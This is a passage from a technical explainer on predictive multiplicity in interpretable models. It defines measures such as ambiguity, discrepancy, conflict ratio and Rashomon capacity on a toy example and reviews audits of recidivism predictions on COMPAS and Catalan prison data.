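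The approximate method in *Falling Trees* adapts an algorithm by Chen and Rudin that returned one list at a time. It builds each list by choosing at random from ready-made rules, using bounds to exclude choices that cannot lead to a good list. Unlike GRAVITree, it can use terms that join several features without adding columns to the data. But it stops after a fixed number of attempts, so it may miss good lists that the random choices never produced.

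### Training on many samples

An analyst can also run an ordinary algorithm many times on different samples of the data and collect the results. A bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Exploring the Rashomon set using rule lists* (van Keulen, 2025), did this with CORELS. To choose the sample size, it used SamRuLe, a method by Pellegrina and Vandin that calculates how many cases CORELS needs to find a near-optimal list. Let E be the error of the best list on the full data. With the thesis's settings, a list found on a large enough sample has, with at least 95% probability, an error on the full data of at most:

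E + 0.025 × max(E, 0.01)

If the best list has an error of 10%, the limit is 10.25%. This guarantee applies to each run separately. An analyst could expect up to about 100 lists from 2,000 runs to exceed the limit, and should therefore check every list on the full training data. The guarantee also does not establish what share of the good lists the runs will find.

Van Keulen kept the 25 most useful features of most datasets, used one feature per term, and allowed up to 13 rules per list. For each of five splits of the data, van Keulen ran CORELS once on each of 2,000 samples of the training cases and once on all of them. Removing repeated lists left an average of 1,771 lists per split for the Bank dataset and 1,654 for Adult, a dataset on people's incomes.

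CORELS returned 1,771 different lists in 2,001 runs, and with so few repeats, there must be many more to find. If it were equally likely to return each list it could find, these counts would imply a total of about 8,000. The total would be larger if some lists were more likely than others. This estimate covers only lists that are optimal for some sample, and a Rashomon set can contain many others. Van Keulen also expects restoring the discarded features to add many lists.

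The features help explain why the lists vary. On the Bank dataset, two conditions appear in most of the lists, and CORELS combines them with many others. From the fifth rule onwards, no feature dominates. Van Keulen concludes that a dataset has more near-optimal lists when useful information is spread over many features that can replace one another. But later rules apply only to people who matched none of the earlier ones, so two lists that differ only from the fifth rule onwards may make nearly the same predictions.

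The results for Adult imply a minimum for how often the lists disagreed, which Van Keulen did not measure. All the lists were within about 1.2 percentage points of the best accuracy on held-out data, but more than four-fifths of them had a recall (the share of actual positives that a list identifies) over 10 points below the highest. About 24% of the people in Adult are positive, so each of these lists misses positives that the highest-recall list identifies, amounting to at least 2.4% of all people. To stay within 1.2 points of that list's accuracy, each must also correctly classify negatives that it gets wrong, amounting to at least 1.2% of all people. Each must therefore disagree with the highest-recall list about at least 3.6% of people, and possibly many more.

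The thesis also plots the share of the lists that falls within each tolerance. The accuracy curves rise almost to 100% within about one or two points because CORELS searches for near-optimal lists. The curves cover only the lists CORELS found, and the full Rashomon set can keep growing as the tolerance widens.

### What a sample misses

Sampling can miss nearly all the good models. On four large datasets, Heile and colleagues ran their quick algorithm repeatedly on bootstrapped data for as long as PRAXIS ran. These repeated runs found none or a small fraction of the near-optimal trees. Xin and colleagues also found that many good trees are hard to reach by sampling.

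Finding most of the people with disputed predictions is much easier, because it takes only one contradicting model to identify each person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* compares two collections of trees on COMPAS. The two million trees from TreeFARMS, with a tolerance of five points on the penalised objective, had an ambiguity of 52.0%. A collection of 500 trees had an ambiguity of 48.0%, so it missed about one in 13 of the disputed cases. These 500 trees were trained on bootstrap samples one-fifth the size of the training data, with varied depths, splitting criteria and random seeds.

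Whether a small sample is enough depends on how common disagreement is in the set. If a share c of the models disagrees with the reference model about a person, the probability that m randomly drawn models include none of them is (1 − c)^m. With 500 models, this is less than 1% when c is 1%, but 61% when c is 0.1%. In a set of two million near-optimal trees, 2,000 trees could therefore disagree with the reference model about a person, and the sample would still probably include none of them.

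This formula requires random draws from the whole set, which TreeFARMS can provide once it has built the set. Repeated training doesn't draw models with equal probability, so the estimate also depends on how much the training runs vary. The AI Act study showed this with artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes assigned at random, with even odds. Training 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 cases revealed far less conflict than training 200 trees on different bootstrap samples of 800 cases.

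Marx and colleagues, by contrast, found that collections of separately trained linear models greatly understated disagreement. This may be partly because models that share training data and differ only in their settings are likely to resemble one another, as the 10,000 trees did.

The model class may also matter. A linear classifier can change its weights slightly and reverse the prediction for just a few people near its boundary. Finding all of them may require searching separately for a model that contradicts each prediction, as an exact method can. A small tree gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction, so a tree that reverses one person's prediction often reverses many others. A few hundred varied trees can then be enough to find most of the groups whose predictions are in dispute.

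The tolerance is a third possible reason. With a tolerance of five points, many different trees qualify, and many of them are likely to contradict a disputed person's prediction. Fewer of the trained models qualify at one point, and the remaining conflicts may depend on rarer models.

Short rule lists resemble small trees in this respect, since everyone who matches a rule gets the same prediction. Sampling may therefore work better for them than for linear models, but the AI Act study did not test it on rule lists. For any model class, a sample of qualifying models may understate ambiguity and discrepancy but cannot overstate them, because adding models never removes a conflict. A sample may overstate or understate the conflict ratio, because training may produce the contradicting models more or less often than their share of the set.

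An analyst can test a sampling method on lists short enough for CorelsEnum to search exactly, comparing the two sets of results to see what share of the disputed people the samples find. That share may be lower for longer lists, because extra rules can single out smaller groups.

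## Measuring how much the models disagree

Once an analyst has the Rashomon set, or a good sample of it, they next compare the models' predictions for each person. Some measures of disagreement describe a whole dataset, and others describe one person. The toy dataset can illustrate both. With the A list as the reference model, the Rashomon set contains the A, A-and-B and A-or-B lists at a tolerance of 2 points, and also includes the B list at 4 points.

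### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues introduced the two standard measures for a dataset. For n people, a reference model h₀ and a Rashomon set R:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is person i's record, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum over models or the average over people is taken first. Ambiguity takes the maximum first, which gives the share of people for whom at least one model contradicts the reference. Discrepancy takes the average first, which gives the largest share of people for whom any single model contradicts the reference.

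Ambiguity measures how many people could contest their prediction by pointing to a model that is about as good. Marx and colleagues argue that these people should have a say in choosing the model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also interpret ambiguity as the share of people who would be left without a prediction if a court withheld every disputed one. Discrepancy measures how many predictions could change if the court replaced its list with a single competing list.

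On the toy data, the two measures rise at different tolerances.

| Tolerance | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| 2 points | 40% | 20% |
| 4 points | 40% | 40% |
| 12 points | 60% | 40% |
| 16 points | 60% | 60% |

Reversing the A list's predictions for everyone with only feature A, or for everyone with only feature B, adds two mistakes. At a tolerance of 2 points, the A-and-B list reverses the predictions for the first group and the A-or-B list reverses them for the second, so all 40 people receive conflicting predictions, but no single list within the tolerance reverses both groups. At 4 points, the B list is also within the tolerance and reverses both, so discrepancy doubles to 40%. Ambiguity stays at 40% because, for each of these people, some list already contradicted the A list at 2 points.

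Reversing the predictions for the 20 people with both features uses the whole 12-point allowance, so a single list can reverse the predictions for all three groups only with a 16-point allowance.

Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy, even at a tolerance of zero. In an example by Marx and colleagues, each of the four best linear classifiers misclassifies a different quarter of the people. Replacing the reference classifier with any of the other three changes 50% of the predictions, so discrepancy is 50%. Every person's prediction changes under at least one of the three, so ambiguity is 100%.

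### Two properties of these measures

Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity. Ambiguity counts everyone about whom at least one model in the set contradicts the reference, so it includes everyone counted for the model that contradicts the reference about the most people. It may also include people about whom only other models disagree.

Ambiguity has a limit too. If the set contains k distinct classifiers besides the reference, each contradicts the reference about at most the share of people given by discrepancy. Therefore:

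discrepancy ≤ ambiguity ≤ k × discrepancy

The toy set reaches the upper limit at 2 points, where two rivals each reverse a different 20% of the predictions. An ambiguity of 30% with a discrepancy of 10% would require at least three rivals with different predictions.

Neither measure can fall as ε grows, provided the reference and the model class stay the same. A larger tolerance can only add models to the set, and the added models cannot remove an existing contradiction or lower a maximum.

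CorelsEnum could compute both measures as it runs. Each time it finds a list, it would compare the list's predictions with the reference model's, mark the people whose predictions differ, and keep the highest number of differences for any list so far. It would not need to store the lists or merge duplicates.

### How much accuracy it costs to change a prediction

Ambiguity shows whether a person's prediction is in dispute at one tolerance, but not how secure the prediction is. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues search for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the reference model's prediction for each person. That classifier's extra error over the reference model measures how secure the prediction is, because it is the smallest tolerance at which the prediction comes into dispute.

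On the toy data, this threshold is 2 points for people with exactly one feature, 12 points for people with both, and 24 points for people with neither. Ambiguity at any tolerance is the share of people whose threshold is no higher than that tolerance. With a complete set of rule lists, an analyst can sort the lists by error and record, for each person, the first one whose prediction differs from the reference's. Anyone whose threshold is above the largest tolerance searched gets the same prediction from every list within that tolerance.

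### The conflict ratio and what it counts

A person's threshold may depend on one unusual list. The conflict ratio shows how common disagreement is across the set:

conflict ratio = models that contradict the reference about this person / all models in the set

Disagreement about a person can be measured as the share of models whose prediction differs from a reference model's. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* instead uses the share of models that give the less common prediction, which never exceeds 50% and doesn't require a reference model. If the reference predicts yes for someone and 70% of the models predict no, the first measure is 70%, which shows that the reference is in the minority, and the second is 30%.

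Under either definition, the result depends on what the analyst counts as a model. The table shows the results at a tolerance of 2 points for the ten written lists, the six or seven that remain after CorelsEnum's checks, and the three distinct classifiers.

| Models counted | Conflict ratio, person with only A | Conflict ratio, person with only B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten written lists | 3 in 10 (30%) | 2 in 10 (20%) |
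| Seven lists after the checks | 3 in 7 (43%) | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Six lists after the checks | 3 in 6 (50%) | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Three distinct classifiers | 1 in 3 (33%) | 1 in 3 (33%) |

The evidence is equally weak for both groups, since the A list is right about 11 of the 20 people in each. But counting the six lists makes the prediction for someone with only A look three times as contested, because there are three ways to write the A-and-B list and the symmetry check keeps only one way to write A-or-B. Counting distinct classifiers removes this distortion but still weights every classifier equally, which is a convention, not an estimate of how likely each is to be the best.

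The AI Act study also proposes δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a threshold δ. With a threshold of zero, it equals ordinary ambiguity. A higher threshold leaves out people for whom only a few models give conflicting predictions, but the measure can then fall as the tolerance grows. On the toy data, with distinct classifiers and a threshold of 45%, δ-ambiguity is zero at a tolerance of 2 points and 40% at 4 points, where the four classifiers split evenly on people with one feature. A tolerance of 12 points adds a fifth classifier, which makes the same predictions for these people as the A list. Their conflict ratio drops to 40%, below the threshold, so δ-ambiguity returns to zero.

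### Comparing models in pairs

Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two different models, chosen at random from the set, give a person opposite predictions. If m models include y that predict yes and z that predict no:

pairwise disagreement = 2yz / (m(m − 1))

Pairwise disagreement for one person is the share of model pairs that give that person different predictions. If ten of 100 models predict no and the rest predict yes, about 18% of pairs disagree. The measure requires no reference model, and averaging it over people gives the average disagreement between pairs of models. Apicella and colleagues calculated it for each test case in their study of neural networks.

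Self-consistency is the probability that the two models agree, or one minus pairwise disagreement. In a large set, it ranges from about 50% when the models split evenly to 100% when they all agree. It can fall below 50% in a tiny set because the formula never pairs a model with itself. For a person in the toy example with only B, the distinct classifiers split one to two at a tolerance of 2 points and two to two at 4 points, and self-consistency is 33% in both cases. The conflict ratio is easier to interpret in such small sets.

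*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced self-consistency, which measures how often two models trained on different bootstrap samples agree about a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues usually train 101 models and, unlike in a Rashomon set, do not require each one to be within a tolerance of a reference model. Self-consistency therefore shows whether a different training sample would have changed the prediction, and it weights each model by how often training produces it.

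In about 29% of bootstrap samples of the toy data, most of the people with only B would be positive, and in about another 8%, positives and negatives would tie. An algorithm that gave each of the four groups its majority label would therefore predict yes for people with only B in 29% to 37% of runs, depending on how it broke ties. Their self-consistency would be between 53% and 59%, and would depend on chance in the data, not on the number of ways to write a list.

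Singh and Castillo apply self-consistency to Rashomon sets and derive a lower bound on its average over a dataset. A simple bound of this kind follows from the models' errors, if the two random draws are allowed to pick the same model. Suppose a share w of the models is wrong about a person. Two draws then disagree with probability 2w(1 − w). Averaged over everyone, w equals the models' mean error, e. Because 2w(1 − w) rises ever more slowly and then falls as w increases, its average is greatest when w is the same for everyone. Therefore:

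average agreement ≥ 1 − 2e(1 − e)

For the three toy classifiers, the mean error is 31.3%, so their average agreement must be at least 57%. The actual average is 82%, because all three are right or wrong together about most people.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Cooper and colleagues plot the distribution of self-consistency for two demographic groups and use the area between the curves to measure how much more arbitrary the predictions are for one group than for the other. An analyst can also compare ambiguity or the conflict ratio between groups.

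### Agreement does not mean the prediction is right

Measures of disagreement use the true outcomes only to decide which models belong in the set. Cooper and colleagues point out that models can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* also warns that if a system sends only inconsistent cases to a human reviewer, no one will check the mistakes that all the models share.

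A conflict ratio is not a probability of error. At a tolerance of 2 points, all three toy classifiers predict no for the 40 people with neither feature, so these people have a conflict ratio of zero, but the prediction is wrong for eight of them (20%). For people with only B, the conflict ratio is 33% and the A list's prediction is wrong for 45%. Someone with no conflicting predictions may still have good grounds to challenge the prediction.

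### Lists that output risks

A rule list can output the risk for the rule that applies instead of a yes or no. The risk is the share of positives among the training cases that rule catches. The A list then gives a risk of 67.5% to people with A and 28.3% to everyone else.

For such lists, Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a person's viable prediction range as the range from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the set gives that person. The table shows this range across the ten written lists within 2 points of the A list, where yes-or-no mistakes still determine which lists qualify. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also allow other criteria, such as how closely the estimated risks match observed frequencies.

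| Features | Share positive | Viable prediction range | Yes-or-no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 62.5% to 80% | No |
| Only A | 55% | 31.7% to 67.5% | Yes |
| Only B | 45% | 28.3% to 62.5% | Yes |
| Neither | 20% | 20% to 35% | No |

Two rule lists can make the same yes-or-no predictions but assign different risks. "If A; otherwise, if B" assigns a 45% risk to someone with only B, because its second rule applies only to people with B but not A. "If B; otherwise, if A" assigns the same person a 62.5% risk, because its first rule also applies to people with both features. An analyst should therefore merge risk lists only if their risks match, not just their yes-or-no predictions.

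Lists can also make the same yes-or-no prediction for every person and still assign different risks. Watson-Daniels and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that put the same person's risk at 9.3% and 40%. They caution that a viable range may include values that no competing model assigns. For example, the ten toy lists assign just four values to people with only B: 28.3%, 35%, 45% and 62.5%.

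To compute ambiguity or discrepancy for risks, an analyst must decide how large a difference from the reference's estimate counts as a conflict. In the toy example, ambiguity is 40% if the difference must be at least 20 percentage points. It rises to 60% if the minimum is 10 points, because some lists give people with both features a risk of 80% instead of 67.5%.

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, avoid this threshold by measuring how widely the models' estimates spread. They give each model a weight and find the central estimate q that is closest to the models' estimates on average. They then choose the weights that make this average distance as large as possible:

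capacity = 2^C, where C = max over weights w of min over q of Σₕ wₕ D(h(x) ‖ q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here in bits. Capacity is 1 when all models give the same estimate. Its maximum is the number of possible outcomes, reached if each outcome has a model that is certain of it. With two outcomes, capacity depends only on the lowest and highest estimates, so duplicate lists don't change it.

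In one of Hsu and Calmon's examples, three models put the probability of a class at 45%, 50% and 60%, and their Rashomon capacity is about 1.01. Two other models put it at 85% and 10%, and their capacity is higher, about 1.37, because they disagree more even though there are fewer of them.

Capacity is hard to interpret without practice. For people in the toy example who have only B, it is only about 1.06, although their estimated risks range from 28.3% to 62.5%. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that values can look small even when estimates differ considerably, and suggest that anything above 1.1 may be important. A court would find the range easier to understand. Capacity is more useful when there are three or more possible outcomes, because a single range cannot describe the estimates.

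Hsu and Calmon recommend measuring disagreement in both risk estimates and decisions. Estimates of 49% and 51% for one person are almost the same, but a 50% cut-off turns them into opposite predictions. The small difference in risk shows that the evidence is close to even, but the opposite decisions still matter to that person.

### The same prediction for different reasons

Two lists can make the same prediction about a person using different rules. For example, a 34-year-old man with a juvenile felony, no juvenile misdemeanours and five prior offences now faces a misdemeanour charge. Both lists predict that he will reoffend. The priors list predicts this because he has more than three priors, and the youth list because he is male and has a juvenile record.

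The difference matters if he challenges the prediction. If the juvenile felony were a clerical error, correcting it would change the youth list's prediction to no but leave the priors list's unchanged. Reducing his priors from five to three would change only the priors list's prediction. Ambiguity and the conflict ratio record no disagreement between the lists about him.

Models can predict the same class on different bases, which Apicella and colleagues call decision-basis multiplicity. For pairs of neural networks that predict the same class, they estimate which input features were most relevant to each prediction and measure how much the two sets of features overlap. They caution that these estimates do not establish how the networks reached their predictions. Rule lists don't require this estimate because anyone can read which rule applied.

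Among pairs of rule lists that give a person the same prediction, one simple measure is the share in which the applicable rules have different terms. In the toy data, at a tolerance of 2 points, all ten written lists predict yes for people with both features. The applicable term is A in five lists, "A and B" in four and B in one. Of the 45 possible pairs, 29 have different terms, so the measure is 64% even though all the predictions agree.

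Merging lists with identical predictions would hide some of this disagreement. "If A, predict yes; otherwise, if B, predict yes" and the reverse order make the same predictions, but they give different reasons for a person with both features. CorelsEnum's symmetry check also discards one of these orders. An analyst who wants to study reasons should keep both orders but remove rules that can never apply.

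Comparing terms alone can still miss part of the reason for a prediction. A prediction from the third rule also depends on the person not satisfying the first two, and a default prediction depends entirely on the person satisfying none of the rules. A full explanation therefore requires comparing all the conditions on the path to the prediction.

### Common misreadings

The size of a Rashomon set is a poor measure of disagreement. Raising the tolerance from 2 to 4 points on the toy data adds only one distinct classifier but doubles discrepancy. In one of the image datasets that Apicella and colleagues studied, ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances even as the set grew to include more networks.

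Conversely, ambiguity can be high even when few models disagree with the reference about any one person. Hsu and Calmon describe an extreme case with 1,000 people and a tolerance that allows one mistake. If the model class is flexible enough to contain, for each person, a model that is wrong only about that person, ambiguity can be 100%. If the reference is perfect and these 1,000 models are its only rivals, discrepancy is 0.1% and each person's conflict ratio is one in 1,001. In a real example from Marx and colleagues, a linear classifier with almost the same error as the reference reversed one defendant's prediction while changing very few others.

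Short rule lists are less prone to this because they usually reverse predictions for whole groups. However, a rare term or a late rule can single out a few people if the search has no minimum support. Publishing the conflict ratios, or δ-ambiguity at several thresholds, would show whether a few unusual lists cause the ambiguity.

Discrepancy depends on the choice of reference, even if the set does not change. At a tolerance of 2 points on the toy data, discrepancy is 20% relative to the A list but 40% relative to the A-and-B list, which disagrees with A-or-B about everyone with exactly one feature. By the triangle inequality, the disagreement between any two models in the set is at most twice the discrepancy from any one member, so changing the reference within the set can at most double or halve discrepancy. Ambiguity stays the same because it includes everyone whose prediction the models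 do not all agree on. Mata and colleagues suggest searching the set for a reference with lower discrepancy than the one CORELS selects.

The models may also disagree more or less about future cases than they do on the training data. Marx and colleagues define their measures on training data, but an analyst can apply the same set of models to other people. If 60% of defendants in another county had exactly one toy feature, ambiguity at a tolerance of 2 points would be 60% there instead of 40%. Neither the measures nor the conflict ratio requires these people's outcomes, so an analyst can compute a conflict ratio for a new person at the time of the decision, as the AI Act study notes.

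A test set gives a better estimate of future disagreement, but small samples add uncertainty. If ambiguity is 30% on 721 test cases, its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. Discrepancy can also be overestimated, because the model that disagrees most in one sample may do so partly by chance. Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that disagreed with their reference classifier on 16.8% of training cases but only 15.1% of test cases. An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the list that disagrees most on the training data and measuring its disagreement on the test data, although another list might disagree more in the population.

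### Which measure to use

Marx and colleagues recommend reporting measures of multiplicity alongside test error. Ambiguity and discrepancy describe the overall effect across a population, but they are not enough to decide whether to rely on one person's prediction. Which other measures to use depends on the decision being made.

| Measure | Best use |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Counting the people who could contest their prediction |
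| Discrepancy | Planning for the effect of replacing the current list |
| Smallest tolerance that changes a prediction | Comparing how secure different people's predictions are |
| Conflict ratio over distinct classifiers | Choosing which cases a person should review first |
| Average pairwise disagreement | Comparing datasets or model classes without a reference |
| Self-consistency over retrained models | Checking whether a prediction depends on the training sample |
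| Viable prediction range | Showing how much a person's estimated risk could vary |
| Rashomon capacity | Comparing estimates for more than two outcomes |
| Share of pairs with different reasons | Checking whether an explanation would hold under another list |

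## What was found on criminal recidivism data

Mata and colleagues used CorelsEnum to measure disagreement across a complete Rashomon set of rule lists, and no later study appears to have done this for ordinary rule lists on any dataset. They used the COMPAS data from Broward County and covered every list of length three or less built from 64 terms. Two other studies of reoffending, one of linear classifiers and one of prison releases in Catalonia, give some idea of how far the results might extend beyond these rule lists.

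### Disagreement at a tolerance of one point

The reference list is wrong about 34.8% of the training cases. At a tolerance of one percentage point, Mata and colleagues found an ambiguity of 29%, meaning that about 1,880 of the 6,489 people would get a different prediction from at least one list that is almost as accurate. The discrepancy was 11%, so replacing the reference with a single such list could change up to about 710 predictions. Because no single list changes more than 11% of the predictions, at least three are needed to account for the 29%.

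If the list that reverses 11% of the reference's predictions is a full percentage point less accurate, that 11% consists of 6% of all people whom the reference classifies correctly and 5% whom it misclassifies, a split of roughly 55 to 45. Both lists misclassify another 29.8% of people. These shared errors keep discrepancy far below the theoretical limit of 70.6%.

Many people outside the disputed 29% also get a wrong prediction. Even if the reference were wrong about every disputed person, another 5.8% of people, about 380, would get the same wrong prediction from every list in the set. If the reference is right about half of the disputed people, that share rises to about 20%.

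The terms come from *Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS*, the public code repository for CORELS. Its COMPAS file describes each person with 14 yes-or-no features, which cover sex, five age bands, three kinds of juvenile record, four ranges of prior offences, and whether the current charge is a misdemeanour. Each term uses one or two of these features. Each list therefore makes the same prediction for everyone with the same 14 values, so the people in such a group are either all disputed or all undisputed.

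Mata and colleagues also tried each list in the one-point set as the reference and found that some had a lower discrepancy than the list CORELS chose. Switching to one of these could at best halve the discrepancy, to 5.5%. If the set stayed the same, the same 1,880 people would still have conflicting predictions.

### What the larger counts contain

The best-known number from the audit is 23,354, the total number of lists that CorelsEnum found. Most of them are not good models.

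| Tolerance | Highest training error | Lists | Share of all lists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 43.8% | 5,679 | 24% |
| 10 points | 44.8% | 11,446 | 49% |
| No limit | None | 23,354 | 100% |

As noted earlier, the jump at 10 points comes from the constant "no" and the many other lists with the same 44.8% error. (Mata and colleagues describe 44.8% as the share of people who did not reoffend, but it is the share who did.)

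The count barely grows after that until the limit passes 50%. Every list has a counterpart with all its labels reversed, so only 11,677 of the 23,354 lists are more accurate than a coin toss, and 98% of those already fall within a tolerance of 10 points.

The total mainly reflects the size of the search. It is 71% of the 32,768 ways to write a list of length three (the paper misprints this as 32,798) and nearly all the lists that remain after the symmetry check.

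The meaning of "a tolerance of 1%" in this audit is also somewhat uncertain. Mata and colleagues place the reference at 1% on their tolerance axis and the constant list at 10%, a gap of nine points, although the errors of the two lists differ by ten. Their definition puts the reference at zero. If the whole axis were shifted by a point, the 1% setting would admit only lists at least as accurate as the reference, and the 29% would be the ambiguity at zero tolerance.

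The counts suggest that the axis is not shifted. The number of lists doubles between 9 and 10 points, where the constant list should enter if the limit is 34.8% plus the tolerance. On a shifted axis, the constant list would enter at 11 points. The first bar of the chart probably covers every list between zero and one point worse than the reference, and the text probably uses that bar's label for the reference itself.

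### Fairness scores across the set

Mata and colleagues also calculated two fairness scores for each list. Their demographic parity score is the share of one racial group that the list predicts will reoffend minus the share of the other group. Their equal opportunity score is the same difference, calculated only for people who did reoffend. None of the terms includes race, but a list can still score above zero because age, prior offences and juvenile records may be distributed differently in the two groups.

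At a tolerance of one point, the lowest demographic parity score was 0.10, a gap of ten percentage points between the groups. At a tolerance of seven points, it was 0.02. The priors list scored 0.083 on demographic parity and 0.061 on equal opportunity, and the youth list scored 0.052 and 0.042.

None of the lists closest to the reference in accuracy had a small gap. This matters because one hope for Rashomon sets is that a developer can find a fairer model in them with almost no loss of accuracy. Here, a tolerance of seven points gives up most of the reference's ten-point lead over predicting "no" for everyone. Part of the reduction in the gap may also be trivial, because a list that predicts "yes" for very few people cannot have a large gap between groups.

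The scores at wide tolerances are somewhat doubtful. Mata and colleagues report a lowest demographic parity score of 0.02 once the tolerance reaches ten points, but by then the set includes the constant list, which must score exactly zero. Their scores can also be negative, when the second group gets more "yes" predictions, so the lowest score is not necessarily the fairest. If the scores come from the 721 test cases, split about evenly by race, each gap has a standard error of around 3.5 points.

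The scores fall into a few clusters at tolerances up to eight points. Mata and colleagues take this as a sign that the good lists form a few families with similar rules and predictions. That is plausible, but lists that make identical predictions have identical scores, so duplicates would also produce clusters.

### Linear classifiers on eight datasets

Marx and colleagues carried out a broader audit two years earlier, using linear classifiers. They built eight datasets from three sources: the COMPAS data, a federal study of felony defendants in large urban counties, and another of prisoners released in 1994. The outcomes included a new arrest of any kind, an arrest for a violent or drug offence, and failure to appear in court. The datasets ranged from 5,380 to 114,522 examples.

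For each dataset, they used integer programming to find the most accurate linear classifier and the competing classifiers that determine ambiguity and discrepancy. The search covers all linear classifiers on the chosen features, but the solver had a time limit and can return upper and lower bounds if it does not finish.

On the COMPAS data with any new arrest as the outcome, ambiguity at a tolerance of one point was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The accuracy of the reference models does little to explain this range, because their training errors all lie between 31.0% and 37.7%. These errors put the theoretical limit on discrepancy between 63% and 76.4% for every dataset.

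The classifier that reversed 17% of the COMPAS predictions performs about as well as the reference model but weights the features differently. The reference model relies mainly on being over 45, being female, and having at least two or at least five prior offences. It gives almost no weight to being 25 or younger or to whether the current charge is a misdemeanour. The other classifier uses both of these features and gives them about equal weight.

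Marx and colleagues also found that conflicting predictions were more common for African-Americans than for Caucasians. When the outcome was a new arrest for a violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans had conflicting predictions at a tolerance of one point, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. Demographic parity does not measure this inequality, because a model could predict reoffending equally often for both groups even if one group's predictions depended much more on which model the developer picked. Mata and colleagues did not report ambiguity by race, so it is unknown whether the 29% ambiguity for rule lists differs similarly between groups.

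Marx and colleagues then checked how much of this a developer would notice with ordinary tools. They trained 1,100 logistic regression models on the COMPAS data with different weight penalties and compared those within the tolerance. Among these models, ambiguity was only 10%, less than a quarter of what they had found with the exact search, and discrepancy was 7%.

Adding a second criterion did not narrow the choice to one model either. Marx and colleagues compared the classifiers in the one-point set by how much their accuracy differed between African-Americans and other groups. For 102 of them, this difference was within one percentage point of the smallest.

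### Comparing the two COMPAS audits

The audits that produced the 29% and 44% figures differ in almost every respect, so the comparison is not good evidence that short rule lists give more stable predictions than linear classifiers.

| | Mata and colleagues | Marx and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Rule lists of length three or less | Linear classifiers |
| Inputs | 64 terms | 18 features |
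| Examples | 6,489 for training, 721 for testing | 5,380, with 80% for training |
| Balance of outcomes | 44.8% reoffended | Equalised by oversampling |
| Reference model | Lowest penalised objective | Lowest training error |
| Training error of reference | 34.8% | 32.7% |
| Ambiguity at one point | 29% | 44% |
| Discrepancy at one point | 11% | 17% |

The most important difference is probably the model class. Small changes to a linear classifier's 18 weights can reverse a few predictions at a time, whereas changes to a short rule list mostly reverse predictions for whole groups. Longer lists, or rules with more terms, would allow some of the same fine adjustments.

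The error limits also differ because they depend on the reference classifiers. With a tolerance of one percentage point, linear classifiers can have errors up to 33.7%, and rule lists up to 35.8%. The rule-list reference would itself exceed the linear limit if both errors were measured on the same people. They were not, because Marx and colleagues dropped records with missing entries and repeated examples of the rarer outcome until the two outcomes were equally common. They report that the repetition had a negligible effect on their measures, so the choice of records and features is the more serious obstacle to comparing the results. A fair comparison would run both searches on the same people, with the same features and the same error limit.

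### Prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo reached a more reassuring conclusion in a June 2026 study of RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons. They used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, each with 43 features, such as age at first offence, level of education and conflicts with other inmates. The outcome is a return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, which avoids using arrests as a stand-in for crime. To label the records, they turned the legal definition into a program and refined it with researchers from the Catalan justice department until its labels matched the researchers' own.

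The training data combined 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014 with 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already reoffended. The test set contained 1,881 people released in 2019. The models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each feature and predict reoffending when the total is above a threshold. No feature that staff regard as a sign of higher risk can lower the score.

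Singh and Castillo ran the search from ten random starting points and kept models that were within the tolerance and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. A tolerance of one point left 78 models. The points they assign to each feature vary widely, but two models chosen at random give the same prediction for 91% of the test cases on average. For models that are wrong about a third of the time, the worst case would be about 55% agreement. All 78 models agree on nearly 70% of the cases, and they mostly disagree about people whose scores are close to the threshold.

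Singh and Castillo call this multiplicity limited, while Mata and colleagues call theirs large, but the levels of ambiguity are similar. If all the models agree on nearly 70% of people, then slightly more than 30% have conflicting predictions. This share is the ambiguity of the pool, and it is almost the same as the 29% for rule lists. The 91% agreement is an average over pairs of models, which is high whenever most conflicts come from a minority of the models. The rule lists might look just as consistent by that measure. Each differs from the reference on at most 11% of people, so any two agree on at least 78%, and the average could be much higher.

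The Catalan figure is also a minimum. The 78 models are only those the search found, and the solver stopped before proving its solutions optimal. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not test whether another qualifying model could reverse a given person's prediction. The gap between 10% and 44% in the earlier COMPAS study shows how much such a test can add. However, their requirements on fairness and the direction of each feature exclude many models that an audit based on error alone would count. They suggest this may be one reason for the high agreement.

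They also tested a rule for settling the conflicts, which gives each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. For yes-or-no predictions, this means predicting "no" if at least one model does. The table compares the rule's results on the test cases with those of their basic scoring models, averaged over the ten starting points.

| | Basic scoring models | Lowest score in the pool |
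|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders predicted not to reoffend | 17.0% | 31.1% |

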